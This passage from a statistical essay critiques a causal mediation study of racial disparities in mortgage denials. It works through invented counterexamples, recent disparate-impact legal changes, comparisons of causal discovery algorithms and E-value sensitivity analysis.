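The 7.9 points are an estimate of the total effect, although the abstract calls them the observed disparity. The observed gap is 7.5 points. Sampling error could explain the 0.4-point difference, because 30,000 applications would include only about 2,260 from Black applicants, giving their denial rate a standard error of 0.8 points.

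The direct part is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.6 points, or about 1% to 45% of the total. The published formula for the correction step adds to the doubt because its signs are reversed. If the model predicts too few denials of Black applicants, the formula lowers the direct effect when it should raise it. The error matters little if the model fits well, and the software may not contain it.

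### Four shares that had to add up

The estimator produces only a direct part and an indirect part, and the indirect part is 6.1 points. To divide those points among the four financial variables, Rajamanickam multiplied the racial difference in each variable by that variable's coefficient for denial, as in path analysis. According to a note under the results table, the products were then scaled to match the indirect total, so the four figures would sum to 6.1 whatever the products were. The study does not report the unscaled products.

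Rescaling can hide errors in the estimated indirect part. In the earlier court, judges refuse defendants 50 points more often if they have neither a job nor a fixed address. Each problem is 40 points more common in group 1, and the indirect part is 16 points. A linear regression on group 0's records gives each problem a coefficient of 0.1, so the products are 4 points each and sum to 8. Group 1's records give coefficients of 0.3 and products that sum to 24. The first total is half the indirect part and the second is one and a half times it, but rescaling turns both into 8 + 8 = 16. Rescaling also gives the wrong forecast for a jobs programme, which would remove 12 points, not 8.

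The mortgage variables also influence one another. The debt-to-income ratio has income in its denominator, so a lower income raises it. Suppose lenders looked only at this ratio, and Black applicants had higher ratios only because of lower incomes. In a regression that included the ratio, income's coefficient and share would both be zero, yet equalizing incomes would close the entire indirect gap. The 2.4 and 1.4 points are therefore shares of the last edges, from each variable to the decision, and don't show which inequality a policymaker should reduce first.

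### Credit scores inferred from the decision

The public records contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate if the lender granted the loan, and from the stated reason for denial if it didn't. The study treats the resulting errors as random noise, which would make the indirect part too small, but the errors aren't random because they depend on the lender's decision.

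Suppose the bail court did not record employment, so a clerk marked everyone the judges refused as unemployed and everyone they released as employed. In the interacting version, recorded employment would then predict the decision perfectly in both groups. A mediation analysis would find no direct effect and attribute the whole 28-point gap to employment.

The mortgage imputation is less extreme, because a denial can have reasons other than credit history. But interest rates cause a similar problem. If a lender charged Black borrowers higher rates than white borrowers with the same score, the inferred scores for Black borrowers would be too low, and some of the lender's unequal treatment would count as a difference in credit. The 1.6 points for credit scores may therefore include some of the unequal treatment that the study was meant to separate out.

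### Why 1.9 points is not a lower bound

Rajamanickam describes the direct part as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. This claim relies on two false propositions. The counterexamples below are original and use invented numbers.

According to the first proposition, the records identify the interventional effects even if an unrecorded cause influences both finances and denial, provided that nothing unrecorded is linked to race. Suppose half the applicants of each race have a professional degree, which the records omit. Lenders deny none of these graduates and 20% of everyone else, regardless of race or debt. Graduates often have large student loans, so 50% of white graduates and 90% of Black graduates have a high debt ratio. Among applicants without a professional degree, 10% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants do.

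| Debt ratio | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| high | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| low | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| all | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At either debt ratio, lenders deny Black applicants 3.8 points more often, so the study's formula gives a direct effect of 3.8 points and an indirect effect of −3.8, although both true effects are zero. The proof wrongly replaces the denial rate that would result if everyone had a given debt ratio with the denial rate among people who have that ratio. The assumptions allow this kind of replacement for race but not for debt.

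The second proposition states that if a worse financial position never helps an applicant, the interventional direct effect is never larger than the natural direct effect. The proof wrongly assumes that the finances an applicant would have if white are on average worse than a random draw from the finances of white applicants. The averages are equal because the draw comes from the same distribution.

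In a hypothetical pool, half the applicants would have little debt if they were white, and lenders deny them only if they are both Black and heavily indebted. The other half would have a lot of debt if they were white, and lenders always deny them. If everyone keeps the debt they would have if white, race changes no decision, so the natural direct effect is zero. If each applicant's debt is instead drawn at random from the debts the pool would have if white, half of the first group, or a quarter of the pool, become heavily indebted, and lenders deny them if they are Black. The interventional direct effect is then 25 percentage points.

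So the 1.9 points could be too high or too low. The records still show that, on average, lenders denied Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar recorded finances in similar neighbourhoods. Whether race caused that difference depends on what the records leave out.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the law in late 2026

The study equates the direct part with disparate treatment and the indirect part with disparate impact, the two forms of discrimination that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has traditionally covered, but neither part closely matches its legal counterpart.

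Disparate treatment is intentional, but the direct part includes every influence that doesn't pass through the four financial variables, so it would include the effect of a neutral rule about savings or length of employment. The study also pools all lenders, while a discrimination claim concerns one lender's conduct. If Black applicants more often applied to strict lenders, a direct effect could appear even though each lender treated its own applicants alike, much as applicants' choice of department produced a gap at Berkeley.

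A disparate impact plaintiff must challenge a particular practice, and that practice must lack a legitimate justification, so an effect that runs through finances is not enough. A debt-to-income limit that predicts default may be lawful even if it contributes to a racial gap. Rajamanickam acknowledges this defence, but the 6.1 points include the effects of both justified and unjustified practices.

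The legal basis for the second match has also changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The regulation had endorsed an "effects test" since 1977. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 but, according to the rule, has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so mortgage applicants may be able to bring disparate-impact claims under it, unlike applicants for car loans or credit cards.

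The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The firm considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

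The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, August 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). By contrast, 14 state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights law, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025, but mortgage bankers are challenging them in court (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). In late 2026, whether a lender is liable for an unjustified effect depends on the type of loan, the state and who brings the case.

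### One arrow the other way

In the mortgage graph, the arrow between neighbourhood and race points towards race, so the calculation compares Black and white applicants from similar neighbourhoods. If a lender refused loans to everyone in mostly Black neighbourhoods, that policy would add nothing to the direct or indirect part. This practice, called redlining, was the standard example of indirect discrimination in the fairness research of 2017. Rajamanickam concedes that race may influence where people live, and expects reversing the arrow to increase the indirect part.

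In the interacting version of the bail example, the total effect is 0.28 if group influences employment. If employment influenced group instead, the total effect would be the difference in refusal rates between the groups at the same employment status, averaged over all defendants: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The other 0.12 would be spurious. The same court records fit both graphs exactly, because the probability of each combination of group and employment is the same whichever one we treat as the cause.

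A job doesn't change a person's race, but the causal direction is less obvious for variables such as neighbourhood, religion or marital status. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with the same pair of graphs. It gives the natural direct effect the same formula in both, which is correct only when there is no interaction. In the bail court example with interaction, the natural direct effect is 0.08 if group comes first and 0.16 if employment does.

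### Software that draws the graph

Researchers who don't know the graph can try to learn it from data, an approach called causal discovery. The PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge if its two variables are independent once other variables are held fixed. It then directs some of the remaining edges. For example, if two unconnected variables become dependent when a third is held fixed, both must point at the third. The FCI algorithm works similarly but allows for hidden common causes. GES adds and removes edges to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

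These methods often leave edges without a direction, and more data doesn't help. In the bail court every pair of variables is dependent, so all six ways of directing the three edges without a cycle fit equally well. Knowing that the judge's decision comes last reduces the six graphs to two, which differ only in the arrow between group and employment.

Binkytė and colleagues tested how much such ambiguity matters. They ran several algorithms on the COMPAS and Adult data, giving them only the rough time order of the variables. When an algorithm left edges undirected, they tried every permissible direction and recalculated the measures of discrimination. In the table, a positive value means a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

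| Data | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | total effect | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| COMPAS | indirect discrimination | −0.064 | 0.096 |
| Adult | indirect discrimination | −0.003 | 0.184 |
| Adult | explained by education | −0.027 | 0.132 |

The highest and lowest estimates of indirect discrimination in the COMPAS data both come from the PC algorithm, using graphs that differ only in the direction of the arrow between race and age. The software's users would find discrimination against non-white defendants if race points to age, and discrimination in favour of those defendants if age points to race. Neither variable literally causes the other. A hidden common cause, or the way people came to be arrested, could link them, but PC and GES assume there are no hidden common causes or selection effects.

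The algorithms also gave different results for the most important edge, the direct one from race to reoffending. PC and FCI found it, whereas GES and a fourth method designed for discrimination data did not. In the Adult data, PC, FCI and GES all found no direct edge from sex to income.

Three years later, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, FCI and GES on the Adult data again. This time PC and GES drew a direct edge from sex to income, and FCI found only one fully directed path to income, from marital status. The earlier study had used seven variables and a time ordering, so different inputs may explain the reversal. But an auditor would face the same choices of inputs, and the answer to whether sex directly affects income changed with them. Zanna and colleagues suggest that audits label each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and accept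 "unresolved" as a result. This is sensible advice, particularly for edges, because one edge can be stable while its neighbour is not.

Real data rarely come with a known causal graph to check algorithms against, so Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, wrote a 28-edge graph for the 15 Adult variables and generated data from it. They added noise, wrong labels and a hidden common cause. They compared PC, GES and two optimisation methods, NOTEARS and DAGMA, with three methods that ask a language model which variables cause which. One asks about every pair, one works outwards from the variables that have no causes, and the third, which Zanna and Sano propose, uses statistics from the data to choose which pairs to ask about.

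The F1 score in the table, which is 1 at best, combines the proportion of drawn edges that are correct with the proportion of true edges that are found. The bias score is the total effect of sex, race and age on income, divided by the variance of income. The last column is calculated from the average effects of sex, race and age.

| Method | Edges drawn (true: 28) | F1 score | Bias score (true: 28.5) | Direct share of total effect (true: 13%) |
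|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.38 | 1.3 | 0% |
| GES | 44 | 0.47 | 14.0 | about 0% |
| NOTEARS | 27 | 0.04 | 0 | no effect found |
| DAGMA | 50 | 0.18 | 0 | no effect found |
| language model, every pair | 69 | 0.47 | 40.0 | 8% |
| language model, working outwards | 64 | 0.46 | 20.7 | 15% |
| language model, chosen pairs | 17 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 68% |

The most accurate graph gave one of the worst decompositions. It was the only one with both true direct edges to income, from sex and from race, and no false one from age. But it had only about three of the 25 indirect paths, because a path disappears if any of its edges is missing. An auditor using this graph would have attributed two thirds of the effect to direct discrimination, when the true share was an eighth. The two graphs with direct shares closest to the true one had more than twice as many edges as the true graph, and both included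 the false edge from age.

The test also favours language models. Zanna and Sano based their graph on the fairness literature and gave the models the variables' names, so a model could do well by repeating common beliefs about sex, schooling and pay. An audit must establish whether those beliefs hold at a particular lender. Zanna and Sano warn that practitioners should check discovered edges against domain knowledge before drawing conclusions about discrimination.

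*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison for heart failure, with a graph drawn by clinical experts as the benchmark. An uncertain graph is less of a problem for some tasks than for attribution. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) trains predictors that should give a person the same result whatever their group, using only the class of graphs that fit the data equally well. On synthetic data, the results hardly changed when that class was learned with GES instead of given in advance. A predictor can leave out any variable that the attribute might influence, but attribution has to assign a number to that variable's edge.

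### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A graph may leave out a common cause even if every recorded arrow is right. One response is to calculate bounds, the range of values that the records allow. Suppose that unrecorded causes of any strength may link employment and refusal in the interacting bail court, and that belonging to group 1 never helps anyone get a job. Then 40% of people would have a job only as members of group 0. The records don't show how judges would treat these people if they were employed members of group 1. The refusal rate in that hypothetical court could be anything from 10% to 68%, so the natural direct effect could be anything from −0.12 to 0.46. With no hidden causes, it is 0.08.

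Bounds this wide don't help an agency choose a remedy. A sensitivity analysis instead estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. A common measure is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the attribute and the outcome to produce the whole estimated effect by itself.

Rajamanickam calculated it for the mortgage study. A direct effect of 1.9 points on top of the white denial rate of 9.5% multiplies the risk of denial by RR = 1.196, and

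E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.196 + √(1.196 × 0.196) = 1.68

Savings, which the study doesn't include, could easily be that strong. Suppose that 45% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants with the same recorded finances have too little in the bank, and that this doubles the risk of denial. The risk would be 1.45/1.20 = 1.21 times as high for Black applicants, which is more than the whole direct effect. The study suggests that only E-values well above 2 indicate robustness. At the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.1 points, the E-value is only about 1.11.

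The study's check also misses some hidden causes, because it considers only a factor's association with race among people from similar neighbourhoods. In the professional degree example, having a degree is unrelated to race, so it would pass the check as harmless. Yet omitting degrees from the analysis produced the entire false effect of 3.8 points, which would have an E-value of 2.1. Degrees and race are associated only among applicants with the same debt ratio. Of those with a high ratio, 36% of Black applicants and 17% of white applicants have no degree.
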